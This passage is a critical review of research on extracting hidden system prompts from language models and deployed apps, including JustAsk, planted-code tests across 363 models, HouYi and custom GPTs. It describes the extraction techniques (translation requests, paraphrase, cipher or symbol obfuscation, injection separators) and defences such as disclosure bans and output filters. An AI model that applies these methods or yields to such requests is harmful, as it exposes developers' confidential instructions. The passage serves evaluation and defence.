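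The longest extraction that Zheng and colleagues describe raises a similar doubt. Over 11 turns, JustAsk went from asking GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI programming model, general questions about the design of AI systems to asking it for a complete template as a fictional example. They say the template mirrors the structure of the actual system prompt, but they did not have that prompt. Because the request was for a fictional example, the model may have made the template up.

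Of the 46 recovered texts (41 from models and five from Claude Code agents), 96% mentioned avoiding harm, 83% ruled out help with illegal activity and 46% ruled out malware. Zheng and colleagues infer that many providers lack comprehensive safety policies. But if the texts are the models' self-descriptions rather than their actual system prompts, a missing rule about malware shows only that the model did not generate one.

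Matching extractions are more convincing when they share details that a model would be unlikely to invent twice. If two separate conversations with the furniture shop's agent both produce the sentence about broken chairs word for word, that is stronger evidence than two general statements about helpful service. The conversations have to be separate because a model can copy its own earlier reply within one conversation. A tester who knows the base model can also ask it the same questions with a blank system prompt. If the same text appears, the model can produce it without the shop's prompt.

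### Whether the models had a prompt to extract

A model has a system prompt only if someone supplies one. In the Claude apps, Anthropic adds one at the start of every conversation. Developers who call a model through an API normally write their own system prompt or leave it out. Anthropic says that updates to its published prompts do not apply to the Claude API.

Zheng and colleagues called the 41 models through such an interface. They establish that the provider or OpenRouter had placed hidden text before the tester's first message for Grok, but not whether either had done so for the other models. OpenAI reserves a type of message for its own instructions, and some open models come with a default system message in the software that formats their input. In one log, Claude Opus 4.5 denied that it had a verbatim document to share. That would be true if it had no system prompt, but a model trained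 to deny having one could give the same answer.

The evidence is better for Grok. *Grok API*, an unofficial and unconfirmed page, describes a short policy text that ranks above the developer's own instructions. JustAsk's extraction also contained policy tags, and it scored 0.89 for similarity with the prompt that xAI had published. A difference in products weakens this evidence, because Zheng and colleagues reached the model through an API, while SpaceXAI (xAI's current name on GitHub) describes the published files as prompts for the Grok chat assistant and its bot on X. A model can also repeat a public text that it learned in training. Still, the tags and product details make Grok the most credible of the 41 cases.

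Zheng and colleagues defend their extractions by pointing to the matches for Grok and Claude Code and to the general structure of the recovered texts. They say that 91% of the texts contain explicit statements of priority, as research on the instruction hierarchy would predict. But their full results table marks no priority hierarchy for most of the 41 models.

The researchers also report a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and similarity to the real prompt, in a test with four models whose prompts they knew. The measurements come from successive stages of long conversations, in which both numbers rose as the model revealed more. When Claude Opus 4.5 reached a consistency score of 0.70, which is low in the range that counts as success, its text had a similarity of only 0.58 to the real prompt. More importantly, all four models had a prompt, so the correlation cannot show what consistency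 score a model without one would get.

Zheng and colleagues concede much of this in the paper's limitations section. They write that for targets without a public prompt, the score "measures agreement across attempts rather than accuracy", and that most of the recovered texts are descriptions. Yet the paper's summary for general readers, in the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML, says that JustAsk recovered the hidden instructions nearly every time. The limitations section is closer to the evidence. The experiment shows that all 41 models would describe their own guidelines fairly consistently, but for 40 of them it doesn't show whether those guidelines came from a system prompt.

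### The comparison with Claude Code's leaked source

A leak of Claude Code's source code made a second check possible. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally included internal source code in a release, as Axios reported in *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The company confirmed the leak and blamed human error in packaging. Zheng and colleagues then compared the source with the prompts that JustAsk had extracted in January.

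JustAsk claims an accuracy of 85–95% on its website and lists the errors. In one case it missed a single command in a list of restrictions. In another it missed two sections and about 40% of the detailed rules on code style. It also added brief reasons that were absent from the source to one set of formatting instructions. JustAsk gives no formula for the accuracy figure, and it is hard to see how a text missing two sections fits the range. Some of the differences may not be errors, because Anthropic could have edited the prompts between January and March.

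Even with those reservations, this is good evidence that JustAsk recovered much of a real prompt from a deployed product. JustAsk's developers made the comparison themselves, but the reference text came from Anthropic, which released it by accident after the extractions. The comparison also shows that an extraction can be mostly right and still contain invented details, which a tester without the source could not have spotted. It doesn't validate the results for the 41 models, because Claude Code certainly had system prompts and would print them.

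### The defence test

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether instructions in the prompt can reduce leakage. They wrote system prompts for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, and ran each in three versions. The first had no protection. The second added one sentence asking the model not to share its configuration. The third added about 2,500 characters describing JustAsk's techniques and telling the model to refuse when it recognised one.

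| Protection | Average similarity to the true prompt | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | – |
| Plain ban on disclosure | 0.676 | 6.0% |
| Description of the attacks | 0.587 | 18.4% |

The percentages are relative changes in similarity, so they do not mean that 18.4% fewer attacks succeeded. Claude's similarity score was slightly higher with the plain ban (0.616) than with no protection (0.600). Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that a ban can backfire, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

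The design makes the remaining similarity difficult to interpret. Zheng and colleagues built each test prompt from the same model's self-description in the first experiment, so a model could score well by ignoring the prompt and describing itself as usual. All four models stayed above 0.5 with the strongest protection, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that attackers can still extract substantial information. To support that conclusion, they would need to report the same models' scores without the prompt.

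A planted secret would have shown whether a model was copying its prompt or describing itself. Earlier versions of the test contained secrets such as passwords for software services, but Zheng and colleagues dropped them because they "proved impractical to extract" and because real prompts rarely contain them. The second reason is fair, but the first suggests that JustAsk was better at getting descriptions than exact text, although Serpa and colleagues used a different procedure to obtain a planted code from most of their models.

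### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A person or model judging which replies are leaks will make some mistakes. They may accept an invented prompt as real, or dismiss a genuine fragment because it looks like ordinary customer service. A tester who knows how often each error occurs can correct the overall leak rate using a method that epidemiologists developed for medical tests.

The correction needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real leaks that the judge marks as leaks. Specificity is the share of other replies that the judge correctly marks as not leaks. If the true leak rate is *p*, the judge will report

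observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first term counts the real leaks that the judge catches and the second counts the false alarms. Solving for *p* gives

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 90% of real leaks, correctly clears 90% of other replies, and reports leaks in 30% of all replies. The corrected leak rate is (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 25%. In a sample of 200 replies, that means 50 real leaks. The judge flags 45 of them and wrongly flags 15 of the other 150 replies, so it reports 60 leaks (30%), a quarter of which are false.

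When the observed rate is low, false alarms can account for all of it. With the same judge, an observed rate of 10% corresponds to a true rate of zero, because the judge wrongly marks 10% of harmless replies. An observed rate of 5% gives a negative estimate, which means either the small sample was affected by chance or the judge is more accurate than the tester assumed.

The corrected rate depends on accurate estimates of the two error rates. If the specificity in the first example were 0.8 instead of 0.9, the corrected rate would drop from 25% to 14%. The tester has to measure both error rates on replies whose true status is known, and those replies should resemble the ones in the real test. A judge that easily rejects clumsy invented prompts may do much worse with the fluent ones that a current model writes. The correction adjusts only the overall rate and cannot identify which of the 60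 reported leaks are false.

The same formula shows the problem with JustAsk's 100% success rate. JustAsk counts an extraction as successful if its consistency score is at least 0.7. This rule acts as a judge, and its specificity is the share of models without a hidden prompt that score below 0.7, which nobody has measured. If every model passes whether or not it has a hidden prompt, sensitivity is 1 and specificity is 0, so the formula gives (1 + 0 − 1) / (1 + 0 − 1), or zero divided by zero. An observed rate of 100% would then be compatible with any true rate.

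## Experiments in which the hidden text is known

A researcher who supplies the system prompt can compare every recovered text with the original. In experiments of this kind in 2023, researchers hid several hundred short prompts in 11 models, and by late 2026 researchers in one experiment had planted a secret code in 363 models. Researchers report high success rates in most of these experiments, but the rates depend on what they hid and what they counted as a success.

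### Recovering whole prompts

*Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) reports an early systematic test. (Its first author is not the Zhang behind output2prompt.) The hidden prompts came from three sets: instructions written by a language model, opening messages that people had sent to ChatGPT, and 153 role descriptions that resemble real system prompts. The 11 models tested included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2.

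For most models, the researchers sent 105 requests per hidden prompt, each in a new conversation. They wrote five of these requests themselves and used GPT-4 to paraphrase them into 100 more. To save money, they sent GPT-4 only the 15 that had worked best in development. None of the hidden prompts told the model to keep its instructions secret.

Zhang and colleagues chose one final guess per prompt and scored it in two ways. An exact match required every sentence of the prompt to appear in the guess. An approximate match required at least 90% of the prompt's tokens to appear in the right order. The furniture shop's prompt has 25 words, so if we count words instead of tokens, a guess could miss two and still be an approximate match. Neither measure penalized added text, so a guess could pass even if it included invented rules or an opening such as "Sure, here are the instructions".

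Averaged over the three sets, exact recovery ranged from 42.5% to 74.1% of prompts, depending on the model, and approximate recovery from 67.9% to 95.2%. For GPT-4, the figures were 63.3% and 86.0%. The two measures sometimes differed greatly. The smallest Llama 2 model revealed 14.4% of the role descriptions exactly and 76.5% approximately, so either figure alone could mislead a reader.

These are success rates per prompt after many requests, so they are a poor guide to the chance that a single request works. The models are also now three years old. More capable models leaked slightly more often, but the correlation between a model's score on a general knowledge test and the share of its prompts recovered was only 0.28, which could easily be due to chance with only 11 models.

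### Estimating confidence with known answers

Zhang and colleagues also wanted to let an outside tester tell a real extraction from an invented one. Like JustAsk's developers, they relied on agreement between extractions, but they used known prompts to learn how much agreement should count.

They collected 16,000 extractions of prompts they knew and trained a small language model to estimate how much of the true prompt each one contained. The model sees the extraction in question together with others from the same target. Because the order of the others should not matter, the program averages its estimate over different orders:

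P(eᵢ) = average over orders π of f(eᵢ | π(other extractions))

Here eᵢ is one extraction and f is the trained model's estimate of the fraction of the prompt's tokens that eᵢ contains. The program submits the extraction with the highest P as its guess.

The researchers then checked the estimates on prompts they had not used in training. For five models, more than 90% of the guesses with a confidence above 0.9 were correct. For Alpaca-7B, the weakest model, the figure was about 80%. The evidence for using agreement is much stronger than the evidence for JustAsk's threshold, because the researchers measured how often confident guesses were wrong.

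But every target had a hidden prompt, as did those in JustAsk's check of its consistency score, so the result doesn't show how much confidence the program would assign to a model without one. The program was also trained on the mistakes of 2023 models, and a current model may invent text more consistently than those did.

A good guess at the prompt can help identify the base model too. Zhang and colleagues gave their guess to six candidate models and chose the one whose answers most resembled the service's. This identified the right model for 71.7% of 60 simulated services. A tester could use the same method to choose a model for the blank-prompt comparison described earlier, although real services have far more than six possible base models.

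A year later, in *Raccoon*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark from the prompts of 197 custom versions of ChatGPT sampled at random from public listings. They placed these prompts in seven models and tried 42 messages, three for each of 14 techniques, plus ten messages that combined techniques. A reply counted as a success if it contained more than 80% of the prompt in the right order.

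Without any defence, the best single-technique message for each model recovered between 84% and 99% of the prompts. Wang and colleagues found each model's best message by trying all 42, which an outside tester with only a few attempts can't do. The average recovery rate across the 14 techniques, using the best message from each, was between 32% and 70%.

### Longer prompts and agents that operate a screen

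Li and colleagues tested longer prompts and agents whose reasoning is hidden from the user. Their program, ExtraHerO, recovers a prompt one part at a time. They compared it with five other methods on 150 prompts, all running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

Li and colleagues scored the similarity of the recovered text to the prompt by wording, by the meaning of whole sentences, and by the share of the prompt's structural keywords that it contains. The table gives averages out of 100 and uses ROUGE-L to represent the word-level measures.

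| Method | Words in order (ROUGE-L) | Sentence meaning | Structural keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 18.3 | 49.8 | 16.5 |
| Asking the model to continue its opening words (RTS) | 19.8 | 60.9 | 20.0 |
| Inference from ordinary replies (output2prompt) | 2.9 | 41.0 | 0.3 |
| Inference that separates style from content (PRSA) | 8.7 | 62.6 | 4.8 |
| Inference with repeated refinement (T-GPS) | 9.1 | 58.5 | 10.4 |
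| Recovery by parts (ExtraHerO) | 16.5 | 75.1 | 30.9 |

ExtraHerO did best on meaning and keywords but recovered fewer than a third of the keywords on average. Its results varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of about 30 points for keywords. These prompts were harder to recover than the short ones in the earlier tests, although the different scoring prevents a direct comparison.

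A reconstructed prompt can score highly and still contain invented duties. In one example, the hidden prompt described a warehouse bot with three tools and told it to forecast demand when stock fell below ten units. ExtraHerO recovered the names of all three tools and the threshold, and scored 85 for meaning and 100 for keywords. Its reconstruction also included duties in supplier reliability, quality control and regulatory compliance, which the real prompt doesn't mention. Keyword matching doesn't penalise such inventions, because it counts only recovered terms.

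RTS obtained a blank stock report from the same bot, with a note asking for a product number. This reply scored 83 for meaning, almost as high as ExtraHerO's reconstruction, probably because it followed the report format in the hidden prompt. But it revealed none of the bot's rules. Keyword matching distinguished the two better, giving the blank report a score of 43.

Li and colleagues then tested six agents that operate a phone, a web browser or a computer. These agents look at a screen and respond by clicking or typing, so the researchers put their requests on web pages and read what the agents typed. ExtraHerO scored 78 to 87 for meaning on the six agents. A direct request recovered none of the structural keywords from any of them but still scored 53 to 63 for meaning. A failed extraction can therefore score roughly that high, so a score must be above that range to count as evidence.

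ExtraHerO's keyword scores on the agents ranged from 4% for SeeAct, a web agent with very long tool descriptions, to 77% for MobileAgent, a phone agent. The paper gives no measure of variation for these results, so the order of the agents is uncertain.

The researchers also measured whether a recovered prompt makes a later attack easier, by trying to make the chatbot print a fixed phrase. The attack succeeded 13.3% of the time without a recovered prompt and 76.7% of the time with ExtraHerO's version. However, the two attack messages also differed in their other wording. The text from output2prompt contained almost none of the real keywords and still raised the success rate to 40.7%, so at least part of the improvement probably came from the new wording.

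### One planted code in 363 models

Serpa and colleagues tested many more models but hid much less text. For their study, Nevan, they took models from OpenRouter's catalogue as of 6 October 2026. They gave every model the same short system prompt with the same 16-character code. The prompt forbade the model to reveal the code in any form, explicitly including poetry, translation, riddles and games.

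Serpa and colleagues extracted the code from 296 models and call these cases captures. Another 50 models answered but never output the code. The researchers discarded the remaining 17 because they could not test them with text, for example when a model handled only audio, was no longer available or required an age check. The success rate is 81.5% of all catalogue entries (296/363) and 85.5% of the models that could be tested (296/346). The second figure better measures how the models responded because it excludes those that could not be tested.

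One of the paper's lists gives Hermes 3 405B as captured and another gives it as not captured. The totals add up only if it was captured.

The rule used to count matches was also looser than the paper's definition. Serpa and colleagues define a capture as an exact copy of the code, but one technique, which accounted for 21 captures, was to ask for the code in capital letters. A 16-character code in the wrong case isn't an exact copy, though it is still convincing evidence of a leak.

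### Why the order of the techniques matters

Once a model revealed the code, the researchers stopped testing that model and credited the technique that had worked. They therefore tried later techniques only on the models that had not yet revealed the code.

| Stage | First captures |
|---|---|
| Request to translate the instructions into French | 116 |
| Request to paraphrase them in English | 67 |
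| Five other techniques prepared in advance | 51 |
| Techniques based on published research | 2 |
| AI agent working alone for about 5.5 hours | 59 |
| Attempts directed by a researcher on the remaining models | 1 |
| **Total** | **296** |

Three more models first revealed the code in French at a later stage, bringing the French total to 119. French has by far the highest count of any language, but it was also tried first, when all the models were still left to test.

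Suppose a tester has 100 agents and stops testing each one after the first capture. French works on 60 of them, and Korean works on those 60 and on 20 others. If the tester tries French first, the record shows 60 captures for French and 20 for Korean, which makes French look like the better technique even though Korean works on more agents. If the tester tries Korean first, the record shows 80 captures for Korean and none for French.

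The real figures show a similar effect. The French request captured 116 of 346 testable models, or 34%. The English paraphrase captured 67 of the remaining models, of which there were at most 230, so its rate was at least 29%, even though the models most willing to translate were no longer in the pool. Serpa and colleagues say that the French captures don't show that French is more effective. To compare languages, they would have to try each language on every model, in random order and more than once.

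### Effort, steering and repetition

Effort also varied by model. A model that answered the French request needed one message. The models that resisted received many more attempts, most of them single messages in new conversations. In the stage directed by a researcher, the listed attempts total 2,723 conversations and produced one capture, from Gemini 3.5 Flash.

An AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote the messages, but the researcher chose its direction at several points. According to Serpa and colleagues, the agent did not change strategy on its own when it reached the hardest models. Another researcher might therefore have gotten a different total with the same software. The only long stretch without guidance was the 5.5-hour run, in which 50 of the 59 captures came from requests written in a language other than English or asking for a reply in one.

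The researchers also did not try the same technique on the same model several times to see how often it worked, and they report no confidence intervals or statistical tests. A model that reveals the code in one conversation out of fifty would count as captured, just like one that reveals it in almost every conversation.

Outsiders could not check these details when the paper appeared because the log of every conversation was in a private repository. Serpa and colleagues promised to make the repository public when a journal accepted the article.

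### What a capture implies

Serpa and colleagues make three claims about the meaning of their results:

1. A capture shows that the model reproduced the secret in at least one conversation. This applies to that model and to a code with no meaning, so it doesn't establish that the model would reveal patient records or that a related model would leak.
2. A capture shows that the model ranked a user's request above the developer's instruction at least once.
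3. A failure to capture shows only that the techniques the researchers tried did not work. It doesn't prove that the model is secure.

The first and third claims are sound, but some of the published transcripts don't support the second. Claude Opus 4.5 called one request an attempt at social engineering and concluded that it should not reveal the code, but then quoted the code in its explanation. GPT-5 nano and Gemini 3.5 Flash made similar mistakes while refusing. In these conversations the model's stated decision was to obey the developer, and the leak came from a careless refusal.

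A model that quotes a secret while refusing to reveal it has leaked the secret just as if it had complied. The difference still matters to a developer trying to fix the problem, because training the model to refuse more often would not stop it from quoting the secret in its refusals. Serpa and colleagues print only one example for each type of technique, so the number of secrets captured through refusals is unknown.

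A refusal can also leak information without containing the secret. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro did not reveal the full code. When then asked to repeat lists of random three-character strings, it repeated all 20 control lists, which were unrelated to the code, but refused 8 of 20 lists that included the code's first three characters. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused 10 of 20 lists that included those characters and none of the control lists, while Gemini 3.8 Flash repeated every list.

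In principle, a tester could use such refusals to guess a code piece by piece, but the researchers tested a fragment they already knew and did not reconstruct an unknown code. Letters and digits allow about 238,000 three-character combinations, so a real search would take many more queries.

### Which recent models kept the code

The overall rate combines current models with older, smaller ones, including many that hobbyists have adapted for role-play, so the results for individual models are more useful for judging recent systems. This table shows a selection from the four companies whose latest models resisted extraction most clearly.

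| Developer | Captured | Not captured |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash, 3.8 Flash |
| xAI | Grok 4.3, Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6, Grok 4.7 |

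The latest general-purpose models from these companies in the catalogue all kept the code secret. They remained in the queue for every stage, and thousands of conversations failed to extract it. This is reasonable evidence that they resist this kind of request better than earlier models did, but it comes from only one code, one AI agent and one research team, and a more capable attacker might have succeeded.

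The pattern has exceptions. GPT-5 did not reveal the code, but the later GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did. Recent models from other companies also revealed it, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. MiMo-V2.6-Pro did not reveal it, although a faster version of the same model did. With so few attempts per technique, some of these differences could be due to chance.

The 50 models that resisted are also not independent cases. Half are from OpenAI, and many are variants of one another, such as the six versions of GPT-5.6. The captures are not independent either, since the catalogue lists dozens of related models from Mistral and Qwen. The proportion reported in the title of *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* might have been different if OpenRouter had offered fewer old models.

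### Forbidding disclosure

The simplest defence is a sentence in the system prompt that forbids disclosure. Wang and colleagues collected 14 such texts from social media, code repositories and custom versions of ChatGPT. They added each text to the prompts and repeated their attacks. The table shows the percentage of prompts that the best message recovered. The figures for defended prompts are averages over the 14 texts.

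| Model | Single technique, undefended | Single technique, defended | Combined techniques, undefended | Combined techniques, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 95 | 90 | 92 | 90 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 94 | 92 | 93 | 90 |
| Gemini Pro | 95 | 60 | 87 | 80 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 91 | 61 | 91 | 77 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 84 | 26 | 88 | 53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 94 | 57 | 92 | 71 |
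| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 99 | 3 | 96 | 5 |

The same defences had almost no effect on Llama 2 and Mixtral but nearly eliminated leaks from GPT-4 Turbo. A ban works only if the model follows it when a user's request conflicts with it, so how well it works depends on the model's training. Longer defences also tended to work better. Combined techniques got past the bans much more often than single ones, except in GPT-4 Turbo, where both rates were close to zero, and in Llama 2 and Mixtral, where both were about 90%.

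GPT-4 Turbo's result looks less secure when compared with Nevan, in which every model had an explicit ban. A model listed there as GPT-4 Turbo revealed its code when a technique presented the conversation as a document to be labelled. The comparison is imperfect because a 16-character code is much less text than 80% of a prompt, and the listed model may be a later version. Still, a ban that stops a fixed list of messages may fail against a new message. Nevan did not test any model without a ban, so it cannot show how much the ban helped.

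Li and colleagues ran the same attacks on GPT-4o with and without a written ban on revealing the prompt. With the ban, ExtraHerO's keyword score fell about 70%, from 49.9 to 14.6, while its score for similarity of meaning fell only from 81.4 to 72.6. The keyword score is probably the better guide to the ban's effect, because even failed extractions can score above 50 for similarity of meaning. JustAsk's defence test relied on similarity of meaning, so it may have missed a comparable loss of detail.

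The ban didn't lower the keyword scores of output2prompt or PRSA, which rose slightly. These methods ask the agent ordinary questions about itself, which a ban on revealing instructions doesn't tell it to refuse. Their scores were very low to begin with, though, so they couldn't have fallen much.

### Filtering the output and changing the model

A company can also check replies before the customer sees them. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that returned an empty reply whenever the model's answer shared five words in a row with the system prompt. With the filter on, none of their original requests successfully extracted the prompt from the three models they tested, including GPT-4.

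They then asked the models to disguise their answers by placing a symbol between the words or using a simple cipher. The filter still stopped almost every extraction from Alpaca-7B, which could not follow these instructions. With the filter in place, they approximately recovered 35% of prompts from a larger model, Vicuna 33B, and 68% to 80% from Llama 2 70B, depending on the set of prompts. Most successful extractions used the symbols, because none of the three models could apply the cipher reliably.

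A filter of this kind therefore becomes weaker as models get better at transforming text. Zhang and colleagues found signs of the same problem in a real product, Bing Chat, where one of their requests failed in English but succeeded in Japanese. They attribute the difference to a filter that looked for the English text.

A strict filter can also block harmless replies. The furniture shop's prompt contains the words "to a member of staff", so if a customer reported a broken chair and the agent replied, "I'll pass this to a member of staff", the five-word rule would delete the reply. Zhang and colleagues measured how often their filter stopped extraction, but not how often it would block replies like this one.

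Other defences change the prompt or the model. Li and colleagues mention methods that obscure a prompt's wording or replace it with numerical vectors, but they tested only the written ban. Wallace and colleagues' work on GPT-3.5 Turbo is still the clearest measurement of training in the instruction hierarchy. The better results of recent models in Nevan may reflect more training of this kind. Serpa and colleagues could not test that, because they had no access to the models' training and no versions without hierarchy training for comparison.

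They recommend that developers keep secrets out of the system prompt and use ordinary software to check important actions, neither of which depends on any of these defences. If the furniture shop's payment system enforces its refund limit, a customer who extracts the limit from the prompt still cannot exceed it.

### Certainty and realism

A planted code gives unusually strong evidence of a leak. Sixteen random letters and digits allow about 5 × 10²⁸ combinations, so a model that prints the right one has almost certainly copied it. Researchers who control the prompt can also change one thing at a time, as Wang and colleagues did when they added defences to the same 197 prompts.

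A meaningless code is unusual in a system prompt. A model might be less likely to reveal the same 16 characters if the prompt described them as a password or part of a patient's record. Serpa and colleagues left that question for later work. Their prompt also gave the model no real task, so the ban on disclosure made up most of the text. A single line about confidentiality might have less influence in a commercial prompt of several thousand tokens.

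Experiments that hide whole prompts are more realistic, but they still leave out much of a deployed product. Many of the texts Zhang and colleagues hid were ordinary user requests, such as one for a haiku. Nevan had no tools, retrieved documents or memory, and there was no company's own filter between the tester and the model. Some of these parts could make extraction harder, while others could give a tester new ways to extract the prompt.

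Testing a real product restores the missing parts, but the tester no longer controls the reference text. Zhang and colleagues extracted a prompt from Claude 3 Sonnet on 13 March 2024 and compared it with a public copy from 4 March. Requests in several languages produced the same text, except that three sentences were missing and one was added. The researchers thought Anthropic had probably changed the prompt in those nine days, but had no way to check.

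## Tests of deployed chat applications

Between 2023 and 2026, several research groups tried to extract prompts from applications that other people had built and put online. They rarely had the true prompt to check replies against, so their success rates depend heavily on which applications they chose and what they accepted as evidence of a leak.

### HouYi and 36 commercial applications

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, tested 36 commercial products from SuperTools, an online list of popular applications built on language models. They started with ten, two from each of five categories such as chatbots and writing assistants, then added 26 that used a language model and had no waiting list. The 36 are therefore a convenience sample rather than a random sample of the market.

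In a pilot test on the first ten applications, the researchers used attack techniques that others had published. Every request to repeat the prompt failed. One application, which they call DecisionAI, lists the pros and cons of a decision the user types in. It treated the attack message as the decision, reworded it and analysed it. Other applications accepted only certain formats or cut off replies that took too long.

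The researchers then wrote a program, HouYi, that tries to make the model read the attacker's message as a new instruction instead of material to analyse. It works in four steps:

1. The program sends ordinary inputs to the application, and a language model infers from the replies what the application does and which formats it uses.
2. The program writes a message with three parts: an ordinary request that suits the application, a break that marks the first task as finished, and the attacker's own request. The break can be a set of special characters, a switch to another language or a sentence that closes the first task.
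3. A language model judges from the reply whether the attack worked.
4. If it failed, the program changes the ordinary request and the break, then tries again.

At least one attack worked on 31 of the 36 applications (86%), and ten vendors confirmed the problem. However, only one of the five attacks was aimed at the system prompt. The others tried to make the application write computer code, write a spam email, add a set phrase to its answer or ask users their age. Counting the results for each application gives this breakdown:

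| Result | Applications | Vendor confirmed a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt theft and other misuse | 13 | 9 |
| Other misuse only | 18 | 1 |
| No successful attack | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **36** | **10** |

HouYi obtained what looked like a system prompt from 13 of 36 applications, or 36%. Reading the 86% figure as an extraction rate would more than double that result. Both percentages are imprecise because the sample was only 36 applications.

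Liu and colleagues mark prompt theft as "not applicable" for the 18 applications in the second row. They suggest that some of these, such as a finance chatbot, might not need a conventional prompt. But they also offer this as a possible reason for the lower success rate of prompt theft, so the label may cover some failed attempts. HouYi stole prompts from the other 13 of the 31 vulnerable applications, so its success rate was 100% if none of the 18 had a prompt and 42% if all of them did.

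Some of the other misuse may also have been normal behaviour. In the pilot, the researchers said that the two general chatbots were meant to answer simple questions. But in the main test they counted both as vulnerable, and one of the attacks was just a request for a common sorting program.

The researchers ran each attack message five times and checked the results by hand. Prompt theft worked all five times on 12 of the 13 applications and three times on the other. The repetitions measure how reliably a finished message works, but not how many tries the program needed to find it. The published procedure sets no limit on that search, so the study has no equivalent to JustAsk's budget of 20 attempts.

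Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may invent the text it prints, and say they asked service providers to validate their findings. The best-supported leak came from Writesonic, a writing assistant with over 200,000 active users, whose developers confirmed that the prompt had leaked. The recovered text included an instruction for an assistant called Botsonic to present the company's products as the best choice whenever a user asked for a comparison. The researchers also gave this text to a model and found that its answers resembled Writesonic's. This is much weaker evidence, because their example question was about the capital of the United States, which almost any assistant would answer in the same way.

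The nine vendor confirmations in the first row of the table don't show that nine recovered prompts were accurate, because a vendor can confirm a vulnerability without confirming the recovered text. For example, Parea, which rewrites users' questions for ChatGPT, replied that it knew about prompt injection and was working on it, but the published part of its reply doesn't mention a stolen prompt.

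### Custom GPTs

OpenAI lets customers build their own versions of ChatGPT, called custom GPTs, by writing instructions and uploading files, and list them in its GPT Store. Researchers have tested far more custom GPTs than other commercial products because so many are public and testers can reach them all in the same way.

Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023) tested 216 custom GPTs soon after OpenAI introduced the feature (*Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*). OpenAI had made 16 of them, and the researchers sampled the other 200 from an online directory. They made up to three attempts on each GPT and counted a success if any attempt produced the information they wanted. By this rule, they extracted the prompts of 210 GPTs (97.2%), including all 120 that could run code and 90 of the 96 that could not.

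Some replies contained only a standard introduction that tells the model what a custom GPT is. This introduction contains nothing specific to the particular GPT, so Yu and colleagues treated these replies as incomplete and tried again. They didn't compare the longer replies with the builders' own text. They reported their findings to OpenAI before publication, and OpenAI fixed a separate flaw in its web interface that had exposed the names of uploaded files, but that fix doesn't confirm any of the 210 prompts.

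The researchers also ran a test with a known prompt. They copied the instructions of OpenAI's image-making GPT, added a popular text that forbids disclosure, and had four of the paper's authors try to extract the combined prompt. Each had ten tries. All four succeeded against the version that could run code, in two to nine tries, but only one succeeded against the version that could not, on the ninth try. The paper's summary says that the experts bypassed the defence "in all the cases", but three of these eight trials failed.

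Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) later ran a much larger study, *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*. They drew a random sample of about 5% from a public dataset of 349,000 custom GPTs and removed those no longer available, which left 14,904. The abstract reports that 92.20% of custom GPTs were vulnerable to prompt leakage, but this figure, the study's most quoted, is misleading.

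The published results do not cover all 14,904 GPTs. In each of the categories "None" and "Other", the researchers considered only 200 GPTs: the 100 most popular, the 50 least popular and 50 chosen at random. They give the number and percentage of leaks in every category, so readers can divide the number by the percentage to find how many GPTs each result covers.

| Category | Leaked | Reported rate | GPTs covered (calculated) |
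|---|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle | 868 | 91.66% | 947 |
| Education | 852 | 93.32% | 913 |
| Productivity | 725 | 94.28% | 769 |
| Research and analysis | 537 | 92.91% | 578 |
| Writing | 429 | 92.26% | 465 |
| Programming | 366 | 95.31% | 384 |
| Image generation | 170 | 88.54% | 192 |
| None | 186 | 93.00% | 200 |
| Other | 185 | 92.50% | 200 |
| **Total** | **4,318** | **92.90%** | **4,648** |

The results therefore cover 4,648 custom GPTs, 31% of the sample. The total also matches the 92.90% in the body of the paper, so the 92.20% in the abstract is probably a slip. Serpa and colleagues repeat the abstract's figure in their 2026 paper and apply it to all 14,904 GPTs. That would mean about 13,700 leaking GPTs, more than three times the number in the results.

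The smaller total probably doesn't change the leak rate much. The "None" and "Other" categories seem to make up about 70% of the sample, so the researchers included relatively few of those GPTs. But the leak rates in these two categories are close to the overall rate, so giving them their full weight would barely change it.

The way Ogundoyin and colleagues judged success is a bigger problem. Their program sent each GPT the same request, and they classified the GPT as vulnerable or not based on its reply. They don't explain how they decided which replies contained a prompt, or describe comparing any replies with the true prompts. The request asked the GPT to repeat its earlier text, starting from the opening words of the standard introduction. They may have counted a reply with only that introduction as a leak, whereas Yu and colleagues would have tried again.

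They sent the same request to eight of OpenAI's own uncustomised models, and none leaked. They conclude that custom GPTs are more vulnerable than the underlying models. But the request refers to the introduction that custom GPTs receive, and an uncustomised model may not have that text to repeat, so the comparison doesn't show that customisation weakens protection against extraction.

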